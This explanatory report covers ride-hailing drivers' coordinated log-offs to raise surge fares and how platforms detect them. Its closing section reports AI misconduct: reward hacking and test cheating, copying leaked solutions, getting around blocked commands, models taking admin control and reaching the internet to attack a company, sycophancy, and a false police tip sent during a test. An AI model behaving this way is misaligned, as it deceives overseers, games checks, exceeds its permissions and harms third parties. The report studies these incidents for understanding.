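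This is close to what the drivers at Reagan National did, but it had a different aim. Salauddin objected to surge pricing, which he said doubled or tripled fares when demand rose, and wanted the government to set a minimum base fare. Refusing rides at peak times would tend to push surge fares up further. The Reagan National drivers would have counted that as success, while the Indian union saw it as a way to show the government what was wrong with the system.

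Uptake was patchy. Salauddin said the response was one of the biggest the union had ever had. But drivers in Delhi, Bengaluru, Sonipat and Gorakhpur told the Press Trust of India, in a report carried by Business Standard, that they were accepting rides and saw no impact around them. Financial Express, however, reported that a six-hour log-out in Bengaluru had visibly disrupted travel at the airport and in several business districts. Both reports may be right, since a city that size can have a shortage of cars in one district and plenty in another.

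The organizers had also given drivers different instructions. The Telangana union wanted them to decline bookings at the peak, while two others told them to stay off the road all day. Another group, Maa Saheb Cab Sanstha, kept its drivers working and preferred to negotiate. The grievances also varied, and included low fares, unlicensed platforms and competition from motorcycle taxis.

Fares rose sharply in some places, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the software. Some drivers were asking passengers for more than the app displayed, and one commuter complained that an Ola driver had demanded an extra 500 rupees because of the strike. A driver who does this needs neither a surge nor anyone else's cooperation.

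### What slows or stops the spread

A driver who hears of a joint log-off has to decide whether the others will keep their word. In Tampa, Mrvos watched a conversation about falling income at the airport turn into a quarrel. A man from Orlando said he had every right to work there, and the local drivers blamed people like him for their low pay. A driver who had tried to train others to organize told her that some wanted to use the collective effort to make quick money for themselves. High turnover made organizing harder, because drivers left before they had learned that they had the same problems.

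Defectors are also hard to catch. One of Mrvos's interviewees said the app showed at most seven or eight nearby drivers, however many were working. If the surge fails, a group can't easily tell whether some members stayed online to free ride, outsiders drove in, or the company intervened. The Boston drivers faced this problem even with a list and a paid organizer.

False rumours grow out of the same lack of information. A driver in Berlin described getting no orders, calling a colleague who was busy, and starting to wonder whether his ratings were bad or he had taken more breaks than the day before. Two drivers can get very different numbers of orders by chance, but a driver who tells this story on a forum may persuade others that taking breaks leads to fewer orders. Because the software's rules are secret, readers can't look up the answer, and a false theory may last as long as a correct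 one.

A tip that works in one place may be useless in another. Some of the drivers Mrvos interviewed had stopped driving towards surges because the boundaries were so erratic that one side of a road could qualify when the other didn't. The log-offs in Virginia relied on a single waiting area and a published flight schedule, and the action in Boston relied on a stable group of licensed drivers. A driver who tries such a tactic alone on a suburban street learns that it failed, but not why.

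A shared language can help workers organize, but it can also limit who joins. Cleaners on the platform Helpling in Berlin used a WhatsApp group for Latin Americans to help each other, and Helpling workers kept shared lists of abusive customers' addresses. An activist who had worked on the platform said that organizing was easier among people with a common background, and that the next step was working out how to reach other nationalities. In Boston, the organizer overcame this barrier by working through each community's leaders. A private vocabulary can also help. Drivers in Nairobi call logging off to become invisible to the platform "going Karura", after a forest where anticolonial fighters hid in the 1950s.

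It is hard to recruit many drivers to a tactic without alerting the company. On UberPeople, when one driver told the others to stay logged off until the surge, another warned that Uber would find out. The first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week, and predicted mass deactivations. The exchange was public, and researchers later quoted it. Uber drivers in Berlin were more cautious. Their large chat groups usually covered only traffic, police checks and safety, and they discussed working conditions in smaller groups.

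The risk of deactivation explains much of this caution. *FareShare* (2025) ranks deactivation among the most severe harms that algorithms do to gig workers. Drivers are independent contractors in most of the United States, so they lack the protection against unfair dismissal that employees may have, though Washington State and Colorado have passed laws to narrow the gap. A driver with a car loan who joins a log-off to gain $10 or $12 on one ride risks losing far more if he is deactivated.

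### How common are joint log-offs?

Field studies and news reports show that drivers in several cities have logged off together, or tried to, but they can't show what share of drivers do so. Uber said in 2019 that the behaviour was not widespread but published no figures, and the claim that it happened every week came from one anonymous driver on a forum. Zalmanson was more restrained, telling Youn that in 2016 and 2017 his team had found "some incidents" in which drivers tried to create surges together by avoiding certain areas.

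Interview samples are too small and too selective to estimate what share of drivers take part in surge actions. If Mrvos had chosen her 20 interviewees at random from all Uber drivers around Tampa, and exactly one had taken part, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. She couldn't draw a random sample because Uber publishes no list of its drivers, so she interviewed people who were willing to talk and others they recommended. These drivers may well have been more discontented or better connected than most.

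A larger sample doesn't remove the bias. The 1,012 forum posts come from drivers who write on forums, and one enthusiast can write dozens. Reporters go where they have heard something is happening, and the drivers who contact them afterwards have a story to tell. Drivers keep some log-offs secret from all of these sources and may boast about others that never worked, so it isn't clear whether the errors mostly raise or lower the count.

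In *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (2021), Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues supplemented their study of drivers with interviews of Uber executives and engineers. Such employees can explain how the system is supposed to work and which behaviour worries the company, but counting log-offs requires the company's records. Zalmanson told Youn that only Uber could detect the log-offs with near certainty. Uber itself said manipulation was difficult to detect at airports, where surges are common anyway.

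### Manipulation or refusal to work

The companies regard a joint log-off as cheating. Uber's rules classify any attempt to game its system as fraud, according to Gizmodo, and Lyft also used the word "fraudulent" in its response to the reports from Virginia. On this view, drivers who are sitting in the parking lot ready to work create a false shortage, and passengers pay extra because of it.

Drive United, an informal drivers' union, answered that drivers were working together within Uber's and Lyft's terms to cover their basic needs. Drivers may log off whenever they like, and Uber says that they do not permanently lose their accounts for declining trips. It is not obvious why 100 drivers may not wait for a better fare if one driver may. The Drive's *Uber and Lyft Drivers Have Manipulated Pricing For Years* accepts the word "manipulated" but defends the drivers because of their low pay.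 The security writer Schneier (2017) called the tactic hacking in *Uber Drivers Hacking the System to Cause Surge Pricing*, and one of his readers proposed "micro-strike" instead.

Whether the drivers at Reagan National were deceiving the software depends on what an offline app is supposed to mean. They were if it means that no driver is present, but not if it means that no driver is willing to work at the current fare, since one of them said that a ride from the airport wasn't worth taking without the surge. Their intentions also matter, but Maria Figueroa, a labour researcher at Cornell University, pointed out to Salon that these are hard to prove. A driver who logs off before a plane lands may just be taking a break.

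As contractors, drivers can say that they are free to decide when to work, and each can turn down a job. But their right to do so as a group is less clear than an employee's, because competition law generally forbids independent businesses to agree among themselves on prices, whereas employees may usually strike together for higher wages.

The Tampa tactic is harder to call a refusal than the one at Reagan National. Tampa drivers accepted requests they did not intend to fulfil, so passengers waited for cars that weren't coming. At Reagan National, passengers faced a high price but could still decline it and take a taxi. An informant told Mrvos that Uber accused the Tampa drivers of "defrauding Uber and its users".

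The two sides also disagree about whether the ordinary fare was fair. Drivers in Virginia complained that Uber took 35% to 40% of what passengers paid. This is plausible, since Uber kept about 44% of the total on Mrvos's 103 trips in Tampa the year before. Lyft said that its drivers earned over $20 an hour on average, while a spokeswoman for the Independent Drivers Guild told Salon that some in Washington made as little as $5. Some drivers can earn far less than the average, and hourly figures can differ greatly depending on whether they account for expenses and the unpaid hours in the parking lot.

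Some observers sympathize with the drivers without approving of the tactic. Avedian did not blame them for banding together after years of pay cuts, but he doubted that log-offs could work for long and thought they hurt the reputation of all drivers. Live and Let's Fly warned, from a passenger's point of view, that drivers would not win public support by rigging the system. In a joint log-off, passengers pay the extra fare but have no say in the dispute. Drivers at Reagan National have also gone on strike openly for higher pay and protection against unjustified deactivation. WUSA9 reported that they asked passengers to support them by switching off their own Uber and Lyft apps for 24 hours. If enough passengers had agreed, this would have reduced the demand that a surge depends on.

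## Price records and platform data on joint log-offs

Uber does not publish how many drivers are online, but in 2019 a programmer could request fare estimates from its servers every few seconds. Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million estimates between 31 May and 25 June of that year to find out whether fares elsewhere behaved as they did at Reagan National. The estimates covered 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Of these routes, 63 started at airports, 23 at convention centres, 12 at train stations and 39 elsewhere in cities. Each location had three to seven days of data, nearly always with less than a minute between estimates.

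### Separating surges from traffic

The fare had two parts, a base cost and a surge fee. The base cost depended on the trip's expected distance and duration, so it changed slowly as traffic built up and cleared, while the surge fee could jump within minutes. The researchers used Uber's local rates to calculate most of the base cost, then subtracted it from the fare. They had no record of tolls and airport charges, so they treated the smallest remainder on each route as a fixed charge. They would therefore have counted a surge that never ended as part of that fixed charge.

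To compare cheap and expensive trips, they divided the surge fee by the base cost and measured how much the result changed each minute:

Δp(t) = surge fee(t) / base cost(t) − surge fee(t − 1) / base cost(t − 1).

If the base cost is $20 and the surge fee rises from $2 to $5 in a minute, Δp is 0.15. For each location, the researchers set aside the minutes with no change and fitted two bell curves to the rest, both centred on zero. The narrow curve represents traffic and rounding, and typically had a standard deviation of about 0.003, or 6 cents on a $20 trip. The wide curve represents surges, and had a standard deviation of about 0.05, or $1, where surges were common. The wide curve's width and weight show how sharply and how often fares jump at a location.

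### The evening surges at Reagan National

On Tuesday 4 June 2019, fares from Reagan National surged from 7:30 to 9:00 in the morning and from 4:00 to 7:30 in the afternoon. Rush hour can explain both surges, because slow trips leave fewer drivers free. But short surges continued until about 3 a.m., long after the traffic had cleared. The surge fee repeatedly jumped to about $10, stayed up for about 20 minutes and fell back, with 30 to 40 minutes between peaks. The peaks were the same height because Uber capped the surge there. Uber Black, the premium service, hardly surged at all that day.

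If passengers had caused these surges, they should have arrived in similar waves. In the supplement to their preprint, Schröder and colleagues looked for such waves in two sets of records. Taxi departures from the airport in 2017 held steady at about 1.85 a minute from Monday to Wednesday. For the hours from 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. on 4 June, the correlation between the surge fee and the number of seats on arriving planes peaked at 0.31, with the surge following the landings by five minutes. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.1, so arrivals accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the fee. The researchers concluded that the number of available drivers must also have been changing.

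However, seats are a crude measure of demand, because some planes land half empty and some passengers wait for luggage or change to another flight. This lowers the correlation even if passengers cause the surges. Drivers also said that they timed their log-offs to the landings, which would create some correlation too. The case for withheld supply at Reagan National is strong mainly because the surges fit what drivers had already described to a television station.

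### Similar fares in other cities

Schröder and colleagues highlighted six other locations with frequent, sharp surges, especially in the evening: two in New York and one each in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. Brussels, Johannesburg, London Heathrow and Paris Charles de Gaulle had almost no surges, while San Francisco's airport had strong but less frequent ones.

Similar fares do not prove that drivers coordinated. Schröder and colleagues thought drivers were probably withholding supply at several of these places, but acknowledged that confirming this might require observing driver supply directly.

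One of the New York locations was Pennsylvania Station, and all 12 train stations in the study had fairly strong surges. A train can bring hundreds of people who book rides within the same few minutes, which would raise fares without any action by drivers. The other New York location was an ordinary city trip, where drivers have no shared parking lot to organize in. The method also picked out Los Angeles and Lisbon, although their fares did not show the strong, frequent surges the researchers were looking for.

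The study has no error rate because Reagan National was its only confirmed case. Estimating how often the pattern appears without a joint log-off would require data from locations where drivers were known not to be logging off together. Short surges are also common. According to ProPublica, an earlier study of Uber's prices found that the vast majority of surges were short-lived, and that fares often returned to normal in as little as five minutes.

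Even regular surges can arise without an agreement among drivers. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) models a region with so many drivers that no single one affects the fare. Each driver goes offline when the fare is low. Once they have all left, the software gradually raises the fare until they return, and then the fare falls and they leave again. This cycle can be stable because no driver gains by behaving differently, although in a dense market drivers earn less in total than if they had all stayed online. An outsider who saw only the fares could easily mistake the cycle for a joint log-off.

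Repeating the 2019 study would be harder now. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft quote different customers very different prices for the same trip. Researchers would need many accounts to tell whether a quote was high because drivers were scarce or because of which customer asked.

### What the companies can see

A platform records when each driver logs off and returns, and where the driver's phone is, so it can check whether the same 40 drivers log off together every evening and return as soon as the fare rises. It can also look for links between accounts, such as a shared device. The New Straits Times (2019) reported that Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, was looking for drivers who faked their location, ran several phones and accounts to earn bonuses, or used counterfeit versions of its app to cancel rides without penalty.

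In *Fraud Detection*, Uber engineers Molino, Yang and Hu (2021) describe a way to use such links to detect drivers and riders who collude by taking fake trips with stolen credit cards. Their model treats each user as a point in a network and connects users who have information in common. It calculates each user's fraud score from data on that user and the users connected to them, and learns how much weight to give each type of connection.

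The engineers trained the model on four months of data and tested it on the following six weeks. Adding its scores to the roughly 200 inputs of Uber's existing fraud model improved precision (the share of flagged users who are fraudulent) by 15%, with a minimal increase in false positives. The engineers did not publish the starting figure, so the improvement could be, for example, from 40% to 46% or from 80% to 92%. Uber was not using the new model in its live system.

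This method would be difficult to apply to joint log-offs. The engineers counted users as fraudulent if a bank had reversed one of their card payments, which gave the model a steady supply of outside judgments to learn from. Joint log-offs have no similar record, so someone at the company would have to decide which past log-offs drivers had agreed on, and the model would also learn that person's mistakes.

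Grab has built a model that needs no such labels because it detects unusual patterns of connections. Its engineers first used it on customers and merchants in the company's food and grocery services, where it uncovered new types of fraud. A similar model might flag a group of drivers who keep going offline together, but its output would not show why. No public engineering paper or post appears to give error rates for detecting joint log-offs.

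### Innocent causes and false accusations

Coincidence is easy to rule out. Suppose 120 drivers are waiting in a lot and each switches off his app about once every two hours. On average, about two of them will go offline in any two-minute period. If 40 do, something must have prompted them, but it wasn't necessarily an agreement. Their shifts may have ended at the same time, or the airport may have told them to leave.

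Drivers can also turn down the same rides without organizing, because each of them can see that the fare is low. Newser's *LAX Is a Surprisingly Tough Place to Be an Uber Driver* describes a man who was 256th in line at Los Angeles International Airport. Drivers ahead of him declined rides such as a 13-mile trip for $9.87, and he declined them too.

Rising costs can have the same effect across a whole country. In March 2026, the average price of petrol in the United States rose by about 40 cents a gallon in a week, and more drivers began to cancel rides, according to Black Enterprise's *Uber And Lyft Drivers Canceling More Rides As Fuel Costs Climb* (2026). Drivers of electric cars said they were largely unaffected, so a platform could compare the two groups. If drivers of electric cars went offline as often as the others, fuel costs would be an unlikely explanation.

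The time when a driver logs back on is more informative. A driver who returns two minutes later, when the surge reaches $13, hadn't ended their shift, but may have decided alone to work only at high fares, as in the model of price cycles. Records of log-offs can therefore show that drivers are responding to the surge, but the company would need messages or witnesses to prove that they agreed to create it.

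Even an accurate detector can flag many innocent drivers if few drivers take part in log-offs. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 100,000 drivers take part, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 900 participants and 990 innocent drivers, so more than half of the flagged drivers are innocent.

A wrongly suspended driver can lose a month's income. KQED reported that an Uber driver named Huestis was locked out for nearly a month over a background check. He estimated his lost wages at about $3,000, a lot for him but too little to interest a lawyer. Uber said the proper appeals procedure had been followed. His case did not involve log-offs, but a mistaken charge of collusion could cost a driver as much. *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* (Solis, 2026) reports that the handling of deactivations was in dispute in November 2026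 contract talks between unionized Massachusetts drivers and the two companies.

### Caps, threats and queue rules

The fares from 4 June 2019 are also the best public evidence on the companies' first countermeasures. Uber's cap was in place by then. More than two weeks earlier, Lyft had threatened drivers with deactivation and Uber had said it had "technical safeguards in place" (Youn and Theodorou, 2019, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*). The fare still surged repeatedly that evening. If drivers caused the surges, the cap had reduced what they gained, since some had described surges of up to $19, but it had not stopped them. The recordings ended that month, so they can't show whether the log-offs faded later.

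Uber did not describe its safeguards. Its denial that the behaviour was widespread was nearly identical to one that Sophos News (2017) had quoted two years earlier, so it is weak evidence that the company had introduced anything new.

The threat of deactivation could deter drivers even if the company rarely carried it out. If a log-off earns a driver an extra $12 and a suspension costs him $3,000, he loses on average once the chance of suspension exceeds 1 in 250.

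Queue rules can add a more certain loss for drivers who log off. At San Francisco's airport, drivers had to stay in the lot to keep their place in the app's virtual line, according to Mission Local (2023). If drivers also lose their place when they switch off the app, those near the front give up an hour or more of waiting for a few extra dollars. Drivers at the back have less to lose. A rule against declining rides can be counterproductive, however. Gizmodo notes that Uber may log out drivers who keep refusing trips, which presumably removes them from the count of available drivers, just as a log-off would.

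Economists have proposed other remedies. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* reviews models in which a minimum price eliminates price cycles, because the fare no longer falls low enough to send drivers offline. Tripathy and colleagues considered bonuses and a freeze period, presumably a delay before drivers who have logged off can return. In their model, collusion can benefit the platform, so a company may not always want to prevent it. No platform seems to have published a test of these remedies.

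### Changes to fares and pay

By 2019, Uber had switched in many cities from multiplying fares during a surge to adding a dollar amount. A multiplier of 1.5 adds $30 to a $60 trip but only $5 to a $10 trip, while a fixed surge of $10 adds $10 to either. The switch removed the chance of a very large gain on a long trip, but drivers still had a reason to log off, since those at Reagan National were already describing their surges in dollars.

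Separating the passenger's fare from the driver's pay could matter more. A log-off may still raise the fare, but the platform then decides how much of the increase the driver gets. Gridwise (2026), which analyses data from gig workers, reported that American ride-hailing prices rose 9.6% between December 2024 and December 2025. Drivers' gross pay per trip rose 3.6%, while platform fees per trip rose 33.2%.

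Uber disputes these figures. According to *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (Shibu, 2026), the company said that they came from a very small fraction of workers and that its share of fares had stayed about the same or fallen slightly. In any case, an average over all trips doesn't show how the companies divide a surge fee.

A European Union directive requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of automated decisions, including those on pay, and how workers' behaviour affects those decisions. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026. According to *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, platforms do not have to disclose exact formulas. A driver might therefore learn that going offline affects the surge without learning how many others would have to join him to trigger it.

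### Whether joint log-offs still raise pay

No public data seem to show whether joint log-offs still raised drivers' pay in 2025 or 2026. Even the 2019 study recorded only the prices Uber quoted to passengers, not how many passengers accepted them, what drivers earned, or how much work drivers missed while offline. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, which reviewed the subject in October 2026, still took its evidence on log-offs from real fares from the study by Schröder and colleagues.

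In early 2026, Argentine drivers for Uber, DiDi and Cabify held a 24-hour national log-off, described in Villa Mercedes Info's *Conductores de Uber, DiDi y Cabify realizaron un apagón nacional*. They were protesting a January pay cut that the companies had made without lowering passengers' fares. The article gives no figures for fares or earnings during the protest, and a driver who stays offline all day can't collect surge pay.

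Bhargava (2026), in *French Uber Drivers Find a Hack To Make More Money*, mentions videos that allegedly show couriers in France using several phones to decline an order until the pay rises. If the videos are genuine, refusing orders could still raise pay in late 2026, at least for some deliveries. One courier with several phones may also be able to do what #DeclineNow needed many drivers to do. But the videos don't cover surge pricing, and couriers are more likely to post a successful refusal than an evening spent waiting without a better offer.

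Drivers could collect better evidence themselves. The 258 British drivers who obtained their records from Uber showed that pay can be studied without the company's cooperation. A group that also noted the time of each log-off could compare the hourly earnings of drivers who took part with those of drivers who stayed online, counting waiting time in the hours. Publishing the results would give the company a list of dates and places to check.

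## Reports from AI training and use

Several AI companies have described exploits they found in their own models, whereas Uber has published no count of drivers' joint log-offs. Outsiders can rarely check the AI companies' accounts, because most of the exploits arose in training or in tests that only the company could observe.

### Exploits that arose in training

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described exploits that worked across many coding environments, meaning tasks together with their files, tools and verifiers. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, quotes reasoning in which some of the models planned to cheat. One model wrote that the tests only called the program's main function and checked what it returned, so it planned to report success immediately whenever the input was empty. A trick like this exploits how the tests run, so it may work on any task with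 the same kind of test.

More recent accounts describe models finding leaked solutions. Many coding tasks come from real software projects whose maintainers fixed the bug long ago, and the fix may still be somewhere in the environment. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that found it by looking through the project's change history, copying the finished code from a leftover build folder, or recovering it from a second copy of the source. These exploits appeared both in training and on public benchmarks. Maco-RL's developers deleted the leaked material and protected the test files so that a model could not change its own score by editing them.

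Blocking one route can lead a model to try another. According to Rogero, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub commands, the agents tried to get around the block with different ones. The Chinese company Xiaomi looked for such routes in advance when developing its model MiMo-V2.6. It had an agent search its environments for exploits, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the agent found many that had not appeared in training and that the existing cleanup did not cover. Xiaomi repeated the search until the agent found no more. This makes the environments harder for the current model to exploit, but a more capable model may find routes that the agent missed.

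Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed account of an exploit caught early. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing the notes on tasks that didn't. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training to return to weights that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, the company had not detected a tendency to reward hack until late in training.

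By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors, so it is not the share that a model could exploit. Automated monitors had flagged some of the flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training.

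Rogero describes a case, drawn from a talk by two OpenAI employees, that the company took much longer to notice. For more than two months in 2026, models in training exploited an internal system for managing software. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the models' access, repaired the faults and continued training, but within days the models found another way to send messages through the same system. Soon after, they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data.

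Rogero argues that training had reinforced a cooperative search for exploits. The quick return of the messages fits that explanation, but it doesn't rule out the simpler one that a capable model facing the same obstacle worked out a new route from scratch. Either way, the repair removed particular faults without changing the weights.

### How a rewarded habit spread to other settings

The best measurements of a habit spreading through shared weights come from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when a user chose it, and this training rewarded playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned one of the creatures.

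Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often in them as in other responses. The other third of the mentions were in responses to people who had not chosen that personality. OpenAI found that, over the course of training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The reward applied only with those instructions, but the training updates changed weights used in both conditions.

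The goblins could also spread through training data, because developers often use a model's answers as examples when they train the next one. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. This resembles the experiments in which agents copied exploits from each other's code, except that here the examples changed the weights.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4, and withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

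Mentions of goblins are harmless, which may be why OpenAI published so much detail, and they are easy to count. A habit of writing code that passes tests without working could spread in the same way, but searching for a single word would not find it.

### How much the rate varies by task

Evidence from 2026 shows that exploit rates depend heavily on the task, so one rate can't describe how all copies of a model behave.

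In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

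| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The middle row is so uncertain because the model cheated in every attempt at several of the long tasks, so leaving out the runs with cheating left no data for them. The true cheating rate on the long tasks may still be well below 100%, since a model that cheats 61% of the time has a 1 in 20 chance of cheating in six attempts out of six.

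An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows a similar contrast. According to Rogero, METR found that the model tried to cheat in about 80% of task attempts in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming test. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic documented 18 runs in which the model tried to recover the answer key, and it succeeded in two. In some runs it worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. The runs were independent, so the copies arrived at the same unusual plan without any contact.

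Copies that are equally likely to cheat may still choose different methods. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking tasks with fixed rules, and all five tried to break the rules in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists methods that include searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task, and probing the test software for the answer. A model often used several methods across an evaluation, sometimes within a single run. Blocking one method would therefore stop only some copies. AISI calls its rates lower bounds. It found no clear trend with capability, and attributes this to differences in how companies train their models.

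Models seem much more likely to cheat when a task is difficult. AISI accidentally gave a model a task that had no solution, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Thaman in which some models that didn't cheat on standard tasks began to cheat on harder versions. This fits the training experiments in which exploits took hold only on hard problems.

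The wording of the instructions can change the cheating rate too, though not reliably. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated 80% of the time both with the original instructions and when METR added "Please do not cheat." It cheated 70% of the time when told not to "reward hack", and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. All the figures are multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 runs, in which case the rise from 80% to 95% could easily be chance.

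Rates in ordinary use look far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases during internal use in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks switched off. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. But a long run can contain hundreds of responses. If each had a 0.01% chance of such an action, about 1% of runs with 100 responses would include one.

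The type of behaviour counted matters as much as the unit. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found that nearly 2% of transcripts contained severe cases of a model overstating its success or weakening the review of its work. Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a public benchmark, and the model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved rather than worked out. The answers to a public benchmark are often online, but a user's new problem may have no published answer. An exploit rate from a benchmark can therefore greatly overstate how often the same copies will use that exploit at work.

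### Flattery in GPT-4o

The clearest case of a habit learned in training reaching a whole user base began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the model could earn reward by being agreeable instead of helpful.

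OpenAI did not establish how much of the flattery came from the buttons. It had made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial by itself. It initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback.

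OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness as the reward, because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a small group of users. A model that had learned to please users therefore did well. No test measured flattery specifically. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial liked it.

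OpenAI had completed the release by Friday, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to a Verge story reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Not all of them will have used GPT-4o during those few days, but everyone who did was talking to a copy with the same tendency.

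### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

Detection took much longer in a case involving a single message. On 18 July 2026, during an Anthropic test, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public web form. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not barred it from submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

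Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. It was re-checking its test results at the time, according to *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, izvestia.kiev.ua's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The police had received the tip but had never passed it to investigators because it was marked as spam. The police called the delay unacceptable.

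Claude submitted a false murder tip through a Philadelphia crime website, but no source describes the tip as an exploit that other copies shared. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents it disclosed at the time to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). In this case, though, no explicit rule prohibited sending the form. Claude agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*. Those runs may have had similar instructions as well as similar weights, so the repetition is weak evidence of a habit learned in training.

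The difference in speed is partly due to the number of people watching. Millions of people read GPT-4o's answers on the first day, and many could recognize flattery. Only someone who reviewed that run, or a police officer who looked in the spam folder, could have noticed the false tip. Anthropic stopped the test, added another check and cut off internet access for its internal evaluations. UA.News reports that the new tools blocked all the unwanted actions when the company repeated the tests.

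In another Anthropic case, copies of one model did repeat the same mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic looked through 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment. Anthropic later extended the search to 481 million transcripts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. In each run, the environment included a false statement that the model was in a simulation without internet access.

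### What a central fix reaches

A company that hosts a model can change every copy it runs. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o by changing its instructions within hours and its weights within about a day. Both changes reached users who had never noticed the problem.

An instruction can suppress a habit, but the weights still contain it. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, then published a command that lets users remove the instruction and bring the habit back. Safeguards outside the model have the same limit. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same weights under two names, with looser safeguards for the vetted customers who use Mythos. A filter added only to Fable would not affect Mythos, whereas retraining the shared weights would change both.

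Copies outside the company's control don't receive the fix. Anyone who has downloaded the weights of an open model such as Kimi K2 can keep using them after the developer releases a better version. The developer can announce the fault but can't make people update, and users learn from the announcement how to exploit it.

Restoring old weights is the most thorough remedy, since the restored model never learned the exploit. But it also discards everything else the model learned in the meantime, and it works only if the company knows roughly when the exploit appeared. Anthropic could accept losing three days of training. A company that discovered an exploit after two months would be more tempted to keep the weights and try to train the behaviour away.

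Training can remove a behaviour in one setting but leave it in another. In a 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Rogero, summarising the study, adds that further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A company that tested the retrained model only in conversation would have missed the remaining bad behaviour.

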